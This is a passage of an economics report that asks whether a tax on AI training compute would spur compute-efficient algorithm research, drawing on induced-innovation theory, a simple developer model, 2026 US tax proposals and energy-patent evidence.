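# Would a tax on AI training compute speed up research into compute-efficient algorithms?

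## What a training-compute tax is and what it might do to research

A training-compute tax is a charge on the computation that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Economists and legislators considered various AI taxes in 2025 and 2026, but most would fall on something else, such as the electricity that data centers use or the sale of AI services. A tax on training would make computation for training more expensive, which would give developers a reason to use less of it. They could train smaller models or look for algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. Economists call the second response induced innovation, meaning that a rise in the price of an input directs research toward using less of it.

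### Training, FLOP and effective compute

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests. Both consist almost entirely of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP. Training compute, written C, is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

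A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute, C, at about six FLOP per parameter per token of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much text would take roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Regulators have used training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 both treated training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The order, which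 President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The proxy is rough, since two developers can use the same FLOP and get very different models. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, relative to a base year in which A equals 1. Multiplying A by training compute, C, gives effective compute, Q = A × C, which stands in for capability. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, and a few years later better methods have doubled A. The same 10²⁵ FLOP now gives a Q of 2 × 10²⁵, which would have taken twice the compute with the old methods. Alternatively, the developer can match the old model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who counted only FLOP would miss the gain in capability in the first case and infer a loss in the second, where capability hadn't changed.

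Developers were already raising A quickly without a tax, so the tax matters only if it makes them raise it faster or in different ways.

### What the tax could fall on

In the simplest version of the tax, the developer pays on every training FLOP. If the tax adds 20 percent to the price of a FLOP, a developer who raises algorithmic efficiency, A, by 20 percent restores the old cost per unit of effective compute. The tax therefore gives small and large laboratories the same incentive to improve their algorithms.

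A version with a threshold would tax only the FLOP above a set level, which would spare universities and small firms but make the incentive uneven. With the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be taxed on 2 × 10²⁴, and a method that cut the run's compute by a sixth would eliminate the bill. For a run at ten times the threshold, the same method would cut the bill by only slightly more than a sixth. A developer already below the threshold would have no direct reason to change anything.

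Legislators could instead tax chips. The tax would then cover both training and inference, because the same processors do both. Developers could reduce the tax by keeping their chips busier or replacing them later, but neither lowers the FLOP count of a training run. Similarly, a data center could reduce its bill under an electricity tax by using better cooling and more efficient processors, while its customers train models the same way as before.

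Tokens are the tax base furthest from training. Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a percentage markup on what a provider bills for the tokens its models process. To compare it with a tax on FLOP, they imagine a provider whose model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and then improves so that the same output takes half the FLOP. The provider's FLOP tax falls by half, while its token tax stays the same. Irwin and colleagues count this against the FLOP tax, since the government collects less even though the code displaces as much human work as before. But the same tax saving would give the provider a reason to fund research into efficiency. Their example concerns inference, but the arithmetic also applies to training. A token tax gives no special reward for saving compute, though it could still slow AI research by making AI less profitable to sell.

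Irwin and colleagues are fairly optimistic that a tax office could measure FLOP. They think FLOP may be easier to audit than tokens, and they note that large cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and whether the job is training or inference. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, is much less optimistic. A statute would have to separate a processor that trains a language model from one that renders a video game, and Albrecht expects any definition to be either so narrow that firms can avoid the tax by relabeling their work or so broad that it taxes everything with a chip. A tax on training alone would also have to separate training from inference, which is difficult when a developer runs one model to generate training data for the next.

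### Correcting a harm or raising money

Economists distinguish taxes that raise revenue from taxes that correct a harm. Corrective taxes are called Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, the British economist who developed the idea a century ago. When an activity hurts people who have no say in it, the government charges those responsible, for each unit of the activity, the amount of damage that one more unit does. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on efficiency incentives for AI companies, gives as examples of Pigouvian taxes a charge on the FLOP each company uses and charges on data-center electricity and carbon emissions.

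Faivre and Cen add two reasons to tax AI: redistributing its gains and paying for its oversight. They also state the induced-innovation idea directly, suggesting that taxes on the water and power data centers use may not reduce the number of data centers but may encourage companies to develop more efficient training and inference. They don't estimate the size of this effect.

The two purposes diverge once developers respond to the tax. If the government wants money, every FLOP that a clever algorithm saves is lost revenue. If it wants to correct a harm, a shrinking tax base can be a sign of success, depending on the harm. Suppose a developer responds by halving C and doubling A. Fewer operations use less electricity, other things equal, so a tax meant to reduce strain on the power grid has worked. But Q is unchanged, so a tax meant to limit dangerous capability has achieved nothing. Gordon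 and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the American debate jumped to "which tax?" before legislators had said what they were trying to achieve. The complaint matters for a tax on training compute because the same research result can count as success or failure, depending on the tax's aim.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Most participants cite the framework in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which separates taxes on computing resources from taxes on the services those resources produce. It treats compute as capital, so a tax on compute works like any other tax on productive investment, while a tax on tokens that consumers buy is a consumption tax. Which of them a government should prefer depends on how far AI has advanced. While AI displaces workers but humans remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood favor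 taxing consumption and treat compute taxes as a fallback. They see a primary role for compute taxes only in a later economy, where autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of output for purposes that no human consumes. Even then, they recommend exempting AI development, the activity that a training-compute tax is meant to reach.

Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a way to raise revenue and set aside their use against social harms or existential risk, so their analysis is not a general verdict against taxing training. Drawing on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they argue that a tax on robots would lead firms to invest less in better robots and more in technology that makes workers productive, and that similar insights apply to compute and token taxes. This is a form of induced innovation, but it moves research away from replacing labor. Their argument is little evidence of whether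 the remaining AI research would become more compute-efficient.

Critics have mostly attacked compute taxes as taxes on an intermediate input, something firms buy to make other things. They usually cite a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that, under certain conditions, a government should leave production undistorted and tax final consumption. Albrecht applies this result to compute, arguing that the tax would raise costs for drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and every other downstream use. The shorter Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes the same argument and adds that computing, unlike smoking, is not a vice to discourage. However, it assumes that the government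 would count compute in tokens, so much of its case is about using AI and applies only indirectly to training.

The objection seems strong against a tax meant to raise revenue, but it is weaker against one meant to correct a harm. Korinek and Lockwood themselves list taxing harmful side effects among the accepted lessons of their field, and an input can cause harm as easily as a finished product can. Albrecht recognizes this and argues instead that compute may have beneficial side effects, such as the inventions it makes possible elsewhere, in which case the right correction might be a subsidy. Albrecht also admits to distrusting arguments of this type in either direction.

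The production-efficiency objection also applies to research, though this has been neglected. If a firm assigns twenty engineers to save FLOP that would have been cheaper to buy without the tax, Diamond and Mirrlees would consider that waste, while someone worried about electricity use might hope for exactly this kind of induced innovation. They can agree completely about what developers would do and still disagree about whether it is desirable.

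A developer who can avoid the tax by moving training runs abroad also has less reason to make them more efficient. Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever power is cheap. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made the same argument in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), but said China would benefit.

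The bills before Congress would tax things other than training compute. On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, and the money would fund a jobs program (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and rise as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

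Senator Ron Wyden's plan would charge data-center operators. On October 23, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced draft text that would also end several tax breaks for data centers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supports the idea, described an earlier version as effectively a tax on gross receipts. The tax an operator owed would therefore depend on its revenue, regardless of how many FLOP its customers ran.

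Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) comes closer to taxing computation. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with a capacity above 1 megawatt. She estimates it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The incentive to improve efficiency would be weak. For a processor that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, the charge would be 1.4 cents an hour, or 0.7 percent of the rent.

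No country or state appears to have enacted a charge on training FLOP, though the evidence for this is indirect. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists options for American governments, from data-center water fees to a tax on robotaxis. None of its 34 headings is a tax on training compute, but it does not cover other countries. Irwin and colleagues discuss a FLOP tax as something governments could adopt. The most similar enacted tax may be in Virginia, where Faivre and Cen report that lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax directly linked to data-center electricity use. A few weeks before the state's budget deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026), senators had proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' backup diesel generators, which is very different from a price on FLOP.

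### Three claims that people run together

The suspicion that a training-compute tax would defeat itself contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One possible effect is that the tax redirects research, so developers put more effort into saving FLOP than they would have without it. Any rise in A has to be compared with what would have happened without the tax, because A would have risen anyway. The comparison also has to account for the tax leaving developers with less money for all research. Efficiency work could then get a larger share of a smaller budget, and A could end up no higher than it would have been without the tax.

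Research redirected toward efficient algorithms could also shrink the tax base, since better algorithms need fewer FLOP to train a given model. But developers may decide to buy more FLOP once each one accomplishes more, which could offset the savings.

The last claim is that danger increases as a result. The simplest form of this is backfire, in which Q ends up higher than it would have been without the tax.

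An invented example shows how these can differ. Without the tax, a developer has A = 2 and trains with 10 units of compute, so Q is 20. The tax raises the price of a FLOP by 20 percent. For each 1 percent rise in the unit cost of effective compute, the developer buys about half a percent less of it in the rows marked "weak" and about 2 percent less in the rows marked "strong".

| Response to cost | What happens to research | A | C (tax base) | Q |
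|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | – | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Weak | Unchanged | 2.0 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| Weak | Small gain in efficiency | 2.2 | 8.7 | 19.1 |
| Weak | Large gain in efficiency | 2.6 | 8.0 | 20.8 |
| Strong | Unchanged | 2.0 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Strong | Small gain in efficiency | 2.2 | 7.6 | 16.8 |
| Strong | Large gain in efficiency | 2.6 | 9.0 | 23.5 |

Better algorithms shrink the tax base from 9.1 units to 8.7 or 8.0 when the response to cost is weak, but raise it from 6.9 to as much as 9.0 when the response is strong. Backfire occurs in both halves of the table, but only with the large efficiency gain. With the small gain, the developer still ends up with a less capable model than it would have trained untaxed, even though research has shifted toward saving compute.

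Danger depends on more than Q. A developer whose own models are weaker because of the tax may still publish the methods it found, and a rival outside the tax's reach can then run them on as much hardware as it likes. A later government might also repeal the tax. Developers could then combine the algorithms they found under the tax with compute bought at the old price, producing the sort of sudden jump that people in the field call a compute overhang.

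## When a higher compute price makes efficiency research pay

In the invented example, the developer got better algorithms for free. In practice, better algorithms take researchers, experiments and time, so a developer will do more of this research only if the tax raises the value of the result. A tax makes each saved FLOP worth more, but it also leads developers to train less, which leaves fewer FLOP to save. If they cut back far enough, the research becomes less worthwhile than it was before the tax.

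### Why a firm would save one input more than another

The idea of induced innovation goes back to the economist John Hicks, who tried in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) to explain why so many inventions save labor. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labor expensive by comparison. Hicks thought this had spurred invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive" (a factor is an input such as labor or capital). *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) describes this as probably the first discussion of the question.

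Hicks allowed for two kinds of induced invention. The first kind is profitable only at the new prices. Suppose hiring experts to select the training data would cut the FLOP in a developer's training run by 5 percent, but the experts cost more than those FLOP did before the tax. The developer would hire them once the tax made the FLOP cost more than the experts, and let them go if the tax ended. The second kind would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had thought of it. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, would probably be of this kind, and developers would keep using it after a repeal.

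By the 1960s many economists thought Hicks had made a mistake. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg 1969) quotes the economist W. E. G. Salter, who pointed out that a business wants to reduce its total costs. If wages rise, the business welcomes any invention that saves a dollar, whether on workers or machines. Labor also isn't "dear" in any useful sense once firms have adjusted to the new wage, because each firm hires until the last worker adds just as much value as he or she costs, and it buys machines by the same rule. A developer facing a training-compute tax would likewise cut its compute use until the last dollar spent on compute, tax included, brought in as much as the last dollar spent on salaries.

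Rosenberg found the objection disquieting, because the people who made and used new technology in the nineteenth century had so often explained it by the price of labor. Rosenberg's own explanation came from engineering. Firms always have a reason to cut costs, so that reason can't explain why they work on one problem and not another. Rosenberg thought they work on whatever is holding up production. In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers began using a tool that shaped the outside of wheel hubs faster than their drills could cut the inside. They could see without looking at wages that drilling was holding them up, so they switched to a drill with an oil channel, which cooled the cutting edge so that drilling could keep up.

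If Rosenberg is right, a tax might change the direction of AI research less than you would expect from its size. For example, a team whose largest training runs keep crashing will work on fixing the crashes with or without a tax.

Salter's objection seems correct but incomplete, because it leaves out how much money there is to save on each input. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on compute and $200 million on researchers. A method that cuts compute by 1 percent is worth $10 million, and a method that cuts researchers' time by 1 percent is worth $2 million. If the two are equally hard to find, the developer should look for the method that saves compute, even though it values every dollar the same. A tax can redirect research by changing how much each method saves.

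Charles Kennedy and other economists built models around a similar idea in the 1960s. In Kennedy's version, as Acemoglu describes it, firms can raise the productivity of labor faster only by raising that of another input more slowly, and they choose the combination that cuts their costs fastest. They therefore direct more of the improvement to an input that takes a larger share of total cost. But nobody could explain why firms would follow this rule instead of maximizing their profits over time. If a firm did maximize profits, choosing both its technology and its inputs gave it increasing returns to scale, and its problem generally had no sensible solution.

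Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, started instead from the cost of research. In his model, a firm about to build a plant of a fixed size can use the existing design or first pay for research that reduces the labor and capital the plant will need. One line of research is better at saving labor and the other is better at saving capital, and both have diminishing returns. The firm spends on each line until another dollar of research would save less than a dollar of cost. Binswanger found that how much the firm spends on each line depends on the price of research and on the total cost of each input (its price times the quantity used), not on the input's price alone.

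Firms stop doing research when it is no longer profitable, which happens before they run out of things to discover. So at any given time, developers probably have some ideas for saving FLOP that aren't quite worth pursuing, and a tax could make them worthwhile.

Binswanger also found that research can shift away from saving labor when labor becomes more expensive. This can happen in his equations if labor-saving research is nearly exhausted, while capital-saving research still has room to grow and saves a little labor too. Similarly, a developer that had run low on ideas for cutting FLOP directly might respond to a tax by working on methods that need less human-written data, because these would also save some FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency would rise, but most of the new effort would go into saving human-written data, which isn't taxed.

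Binswanger's firm can't respond to higher costs by building a smaller plant, but a developer's obvious response to a training-compute tax is to do a smaller training run.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

The modern theory allows for this response. It also avoids the difficulty of the 1960s by separating the companies that invent from those that use the inventions. Each inventor has a monopoly on its own technology and chooses what to invent based on where it can earn the most.

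*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two forces that affect whether inventors focus on a scarce input or an abundant one. The price effect encourages inventions that help people use a scarce input, because what that input produces sells for more. The market-size effect encourages inventions for an abundant input, because more of it is in use and the inventor can sell to more customers. After a tax on compute, a company that sells software for training models with fewer FLOP could charge each customer more for every FLOP the software saved. But customers would also be running fewer FLOP, so the software would save fewer of them.

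The elasticity of substitution determines which force is stronger. It measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. For example, if compute becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to labor, an elasticity of 0.5 means that firms reduce the ratio of compute to labor by half a percent. When the elasticity is below 1, firms cannot easily replace the scarce input, so the price effect is stronger and inventors work on making that input more productive. When it is above 1, firms switch to the abundant input so readily that inventors work on improving that input instead.

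### A model of one developer

The same two forces appear in a deliberately simple model of a single developer that does its own research. The model was built for this report, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

The developer buys compute at a pre-tax price of p per FLOP and pays tax at rate τ, so each FLOP costs p(1 + τ). One FLOP gives it A units of effective compute. The cost of one unit of effective compute is therefore

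p(1 + τ) / A.

When this cost rises by 1 percent, the developer buys ε percent less effective compute. ε is the demand elasticity, and the model treats it as constant. If D stands for the size of the developer's market, then

Q = D × [p(1 + τ) / A]^(−ε).

Multiplying this quantity by the cost of each unit gives the developer's compute bill, tax included:

bill = D × [p(1 + τ) / A]^(1−ε).

Suppose a researcher finds a way to raise A by 1 percent. The developer can then train the same model with about 1 percent fewer FLOP and save the same share of the bill. It may prefer to put some of the saving into a more capable model, but when the gain in A is small, this hardly changes what the discovery is worth, because the developer was already buying effective compute up to the point where a little more was worth only what it cost.

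The tax therefore raises the reward for efficiency research only if it raises the compute bill. Under the formula, the bill rises when ε is below 1, because the exponent 1 − ε is then positive.

Suppose a developer has an untaxed compute bill of $1 billion, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency is worth $10 million. The government then imposes a 50 percent tax. If ε is 0.5, the developer cuts back too little to offset the tax, so its bill rises to $1.22 billion and the same gain is worth $12.2 million. If ε is 1.5, it cuts back so much that the bill falls to $816 million and the gain is worth $8.2 million. If ε is exactly 1, the bill stays at $1 billion and the reward for research doesn't change, although a third of the bill now goes to the government.

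The same condition decides whether better algorithms shrink the tax base. Dividing effective compute by A gives the number of FLOP the developer buys:

C = D × [p(1 + τ)]^(−ε) × A^(ε−1).

At a constant tax rate, raising A lowers C if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. If A doubles, a developer with an ε of 0.5 uses 29 percent fewer FLOP, while one with an ε of 1.5 uses 41 percent more.

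A more general theory leads to the same condition. The main theorem of *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2009) is that a shortage of labor encourages technological advance when technology is strongly labor saving, meaning that improving it reduces the value of an extra worker, and discourages it when improvements raise that value.

The theorem applies to a training-compute tax if a FLOP takes the place of the worker. A better algorithm gets more work out of an extra FLOP, but it also gives the developer more effective compute already, which makes additional work less valuable. If ε is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in A makes each FLOP do 1 percent more work, but the value of each unit of work falls by 1/ε percent, or 2 percent. An extra FLOP is then worth about 1 percent less than before, so a higher compute price encourages efficiency research. If ε is 1.5, the value of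 each unit of work falls by only two-thirds of a percent, so an extra FLOP is worth more and a higher compute price discourages the research. The two changes cancel out when ε is 1.

Acemoglu notes that in most growth models better technology makes labor more valuable, so labor scarcity discourages innovation, but that this usually results from the equations the modelers chose. Similar caution applies to the developer here, whose real demand might respond little to a small tax and a great deal to a large one. In that case, a low rate would encourage efficiency research and a high rate would discourage it.

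### What a 50 percent tax would do

To find how far A moves, the model needs a cost of research. Suppose that reaching efficiency A costs the developer kA, where k is a constant, and that the government doesn't tax this spending. (In reality the tax would probably fall on some of it, since experiments use compute too.) A further 1 percent of A then costs 1 percent of kA and saves 1 percent of the compute bill. The developer stops when the two are equal:

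kA = D × [p(1 + τ) / A]^(1−ε).

The solution for A is proportional to (1 + τ)^((1−ε)/(2−ε)). For a 50 percent tax and an ε of 0.5, this factor is 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.14, so the developer's algorithms are 14 percent more efficient than they would be without the tax. The cost of a unit of effective compute rises by 31 percent instead of 50 percent, and the developer buys 13 percent less of it. The table gives these changes for three values of ε, relative to the same developer without a tax.

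| ε | A | C (tax base) | Q | C and Q if A did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −24% | −13% | −18% |
| 1.0 | 0 | −33% | −33% | −33% |
| 1.5 | −33% | −56% | −70% | −46% |

In the bottom row, the developer does less research than it would have done without the tax, and finishes the period with algorithms a third less efficient than they would have been. This makes effective compute even more expensive than the tax alone would, so the developer buys even less of it. Capability falls by 70 percent, compared with 46 percent if research had carried on as before. With an ε of 0.5, the developer does more research instead, which makes up for part of the loss.

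The tax's effect on research leaves the tax base smaller than it would be with unchanged algorithms, whether ε is 0.5 or 1.5. At 0.5, the tax increases research, and better algorithms shrink the base. At 1.5, better algorithms would enlarge the base, but the tax reduces research. For the developer that used to spend $1 billion, an official who ignored the research response would expect about $408 million in revenue at an ε of 0.5 and $272 million at 1.5, while the government would collect about $382 million and $222 million.

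The sizes of the effects in the table depend heavily on the assumed cost of research. If the cost rises with the square of A, so that further gains quickly become harder to find, the 50 percent tax raises A by only 8 percent when ε is 0.5 and lowers it by 13 percent when ε is 1.5. The direction is the same under both assumptions. The model also breaks down as ε approaches 2, where every gain in efficiency increases the compute bill so much that further research always pays. The 70 percent figure is therefore probably best read as a sign of the direction, not as a forecast.

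Capability falls in every row. It would rise only if the developer increased A by a larger percentage than the tax increased the price of a FLOP, because only then would effective compute become cheaper. That can't happen in this model. Even a developer that insisted on the same capability at any cost, with an ε of 0, would respond to a 50 percent tax by raising A by only 22 percent, and would use the gain to reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. In the earlier invented example, which had a 20 percent tax, capability increased only when A rose by 30 percent. In this model, a 20 percent tax raises A by just under 10 percent at most. The tax could therefore backfire only through something the model leaves out, such as a discovery too large to buy in small steps.

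### What makes developers more or less sensitive to cost

Demand elasticity is different from the elasticity of substitution in Acemoglu's theory, though the two are related. A developer can respond to expensive compute by replacing it with other inputs, such as better data or more researchers. It can also pass the cost on to its customers, sell less and train smaller models. A textbook formula combines the two responses:

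ε = (1 − s) × σ + s × η.

Here s is effective compute's share of the developer's total costs, σ is the elasticity of substitution between effective compute and other inputs, and η is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the developer's price rises by 1 percent. The formula applies when the developer passes on its costs in full and can buy its other inputs at a constant price.

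Suppose that other inputs are poor substitutes for compute, with a σ of 0.4, and that customers are fairly sensitive to price, with an η of 1.5. If compute makes up 30 percent of a developer's costs, ε is 0.73 and a small tax encourages efficiency research. If compute makes up 60 percent, ε is 1.06 and the tax slightly discourages it. The developer that relies most on compute may therefore be the one that cuts its efficiency research, because the tax raises its prices more and drives away more of its customers.

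The formula can also give different elasticities for two developers that use the same technology. η is high for a taxed developer if its customers can easily switch to an untaxed rival. A tax on every developer leaves customers no untaxed rival to switch to, so η is lower and the incentive for efficiency research is stronger. This is separate from the problem of developers moving their training runs abroad, because customers can switch even if the developer stays where it is.

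### The cap-and-trade theorem

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi offer an apparent proof that pricing computation would make AI more efficient. They propose that a government give large AI companies free allowances each year for the power they use to run their models. A company that needs fewer allowances than it receives can sell the rest or save them for later, and one that exceeds them pays a heavy penalty. The scheme covers inference but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI computation would be unrealistic and would damage advanced research.

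Their argument begins with a company that uses x FLOP a year for inference. Its models make fewer errors when it uses more computation, so its loss, a measure of error, is x^(−k). In their notation, k is a positive number that describes how quickly errors fall with more computation, and it has nothing to do with the research cost in the developer model. Each FLOP costs the company a. It chooses x to make −x^(−k) − ax as large as possible, and setting the derivative to zero gives

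x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Allowances for each FLOP then trade at a price of b. A company short of allowances pays b for every extra FLOP, and a company with a surplus gives up b by using an allowance it could have sold. Either way, a FLOP now costs a + b, and the company chooses

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Since a + b is greater than a, the company uses fewer FLOP. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula because it affects the company's wealth but not the cost of one more FLOP. A tax of b on each FLOP would therefore lead to the same x*, so the theorem, which is correct within its assumptions, also applies to a tax.

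However, the company's algorithms never change in Bornstein and Bedi's model. They mention that k can be larger if fewer FLOP are enough to reach a given loss, but the company can't choose k or pay to improve it. Suppose that k is 1, a is 0.01 and the allowance price adds 50 percent to the cost of a FLOP. The company reduces its computation from 10 units to 8.2, and its loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Saving computation by accepting worse results might satisfy someone who cares about electricity, but it isn't evidence that the company would look for better algorithms.

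Writing the loss as (Ax)^(−k) adds algorithmic efficiency, A, to Bornstein and Bedi's formula and gives the developer model with an ε of 1/(k + 1). Because ε is below 1 for any positive k, a higher price always raises the company's spending on computation and makes efficiency research more rewarding. Bornstein and Bedi could therefore have proved the stronger claim, but only because their loss function rules out an elasticity above 1. Even then, the incentive could be tiny. If k is 0.05, ε is 0.95, and a 50 percent increase in the cost of a FLOP makes a given efficiency gain only 2 percent more valuable.

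The assumption is hard to justify for a company with paying customers, who may use AI much more when it becomes cheaper. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold while total emissions from AI kept rising with use. AI might have become more popular anyway, so this doesn't show that ε is above 1. But their utility function doesn't include customers, so it can't account for lower costs attracting more of them.

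The proposed rule for distributing allowances creates another problem. Each company's allocation would be the number of FLOP it uses, multiplied by a benchmark in watts per FLOP and by an adjustment factor. If a company found an algorithm that needed half as many FLOP to serve the same customers, it would eventually receive half as many allowances. It would save on computation now but lose free allowances later, which removes much of the reward for the discovery. The theorem doesn't account for this loss because it assumes a fixed allocation. Under the benchmark, companies also gain by using less power per FLOP, which they can do by buying better chips, without improving an algorithm. Both problems come from the allocation rule, so a plain tax on FLOP would avoid them.

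Bornstein and Bedi base their broader claim that charges encourage innovation partly on the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek under American chip export controls. They also cite the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation can spur enough innovation to make firms more productive. Acemoglu considers the theoretical foundations of this hypothesis unclear. When competitive firms choose their own technology and nobody else benefits from it, a small change in technology caused by scarcity does not increase the economy's net output, because the firms had already made every improvement that was worth its cost. Similarly, in the developer model, the tax can make algorithms more efficient, but at pre-tax prices the extra research costs more than the compute it saves, unless other developers can use the results too.

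## What energy prices and carbon charges did to energy-saving invention

In the developer model, a tax could encourage or discourage efficiency research, depending on a demand elasticity that nobody knows very well. Most of the evidence on what happens in practice comes from energy, whose price has risen sharply several times since 1970 because of embargoes, shortages, taxes and carbon markets. Economists have studied whether inventors then worked harder on saving energy.

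### Patents after the oil shocks

American inventors filed 10 successful patent applications for solar energy in 1972, 104 in 1974, during the first oil crisis, and 218 in 1975. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how much energy prices contribute to such increases.

Popp counted patents by the year of application, which is close to when the research took place, and divided the number in each energy technology by the total number of American patents. This removes the effect of anything that changes patenting equally in every field, such as a new patent law. Popp also assumed that inventors predicted future energy prices from past prices, giving recent years more weight.

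Popp (2003), in *Lessons from Patents*, puts the long-run elasticity at 0.354 across 11 technologies. If energy prices rise by 10 percent and stay there, the share of patents that concern energy eventually grows by about 3.5 percent, for example from 2 percent of all patents to 2.07 percent. The response was fairly quick. Each year's price counted for 83 percent as much as the following year's, so about 61 percent of the full effect arrived within five years and 85 percent within ten. (Popp gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, but those two figures seem to have changed places.)

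Invention depended on more than energy prices. Solar patent applications peaked at 367 in 1977 and fell to 208 in 1981, although energy prices kept rising until that year. Popp suspected that inventors were running out of good ideas, and tested this with patent citations. Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so a patent that opens up new possibilities should collect more citations. In most energy technologies, inventors were less likely to cite newer patents than older ones, which is consistent with his suspicion.

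*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999), an earlier draft of the article, found that in an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8 percent, while changes in energy prices moved it by 3.4 percent. This probably fits Rosenberg's view that firms work on whatever technical problem is holding them up. A training-compute tax might likewise matter less than whether researchers have promising ideas to pursue.

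Popp's estimate depends heavily on the citation measure. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, the price elasticity became negative. One sensible reason to prefer citations is that ideas run out fastest when the most people are looking for them, which is when prices are high, and a steady trend can't capture that. Still, the estimate is weaker than its three decimal places suggest, because changing one control variable reverses its sign.

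Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same effect in different data. They compared industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that when energy prices had been 10 percent higher on average over the previous five years, the number of green patents was 3.4 percent higher. The effect was also larger when the lag between the price and the patent was longer. Two elasticities of about a third make it less likely that Popp's result is peculiar to American data, though they don't prove that other inputs would behave in the same way.

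Some of the early response may not have been new research. In the 1999 draft, patents for energy-producing technologies such as solar and wind power rose by about 1.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in the current energy price, but most of the increase disappeared the next year. Popp suggested that inventors already knew how to make these technologies and had been waiting for energy prices high enough to justify selling them. If AI developers have a similar stock of unused ideas, a tax would produce a burst of efficiency gains in its first year or two, and anyone who projected from those years would overestimate later gains.

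### From patents to actual efficiency

None of these figures measures energy savings. A patent is evidence that somebody did research and thought the result worth protecting. Most patents have little commercial value, and many inventions are never patented because an application would reveal them to competitors. So a 3.5 percent increase in patents could accompany a much larger or smaller increase in efficiency.

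Research can even increase without showing up in patent records. In 1997 the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared American industries. According to Popp's summary, they found that 10 percent more spending on pollution control went with about 1.5 percent more research. They found no relationship between that spending and patents.

Patent counts alone can mislead about how a policy affected a technology, as they do for sulfur scrubbers, which clean the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide. Engineers patented many improvements, but these only made scrubbers cheaper to run, since plants gained nothing by exceeding 90 percent. After Congress replaced the rule with tradable permits, which made every ton of sulfur cost money, engineers patented fewer inventions,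 but the new ones helped scrubbers remove more sulfur.

In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins avoided the problem by studying products instead. From decades of Sears catalogs, they recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters. They used these data to estimate how much more it cost to build a model that used less energy, and how this changed between 1958 and 1993.

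Manufacturers can make their products more efficient by finding designs that reduce both a machine's cost and its energy use, by finding designs that make efficiency in particular cheaper to provide, or by selling more of the efficient models they already know how to build. Newell and colleagues tested whether energy prices affected each of these, mostly allowing three years for manufacturers to redesign and retool.

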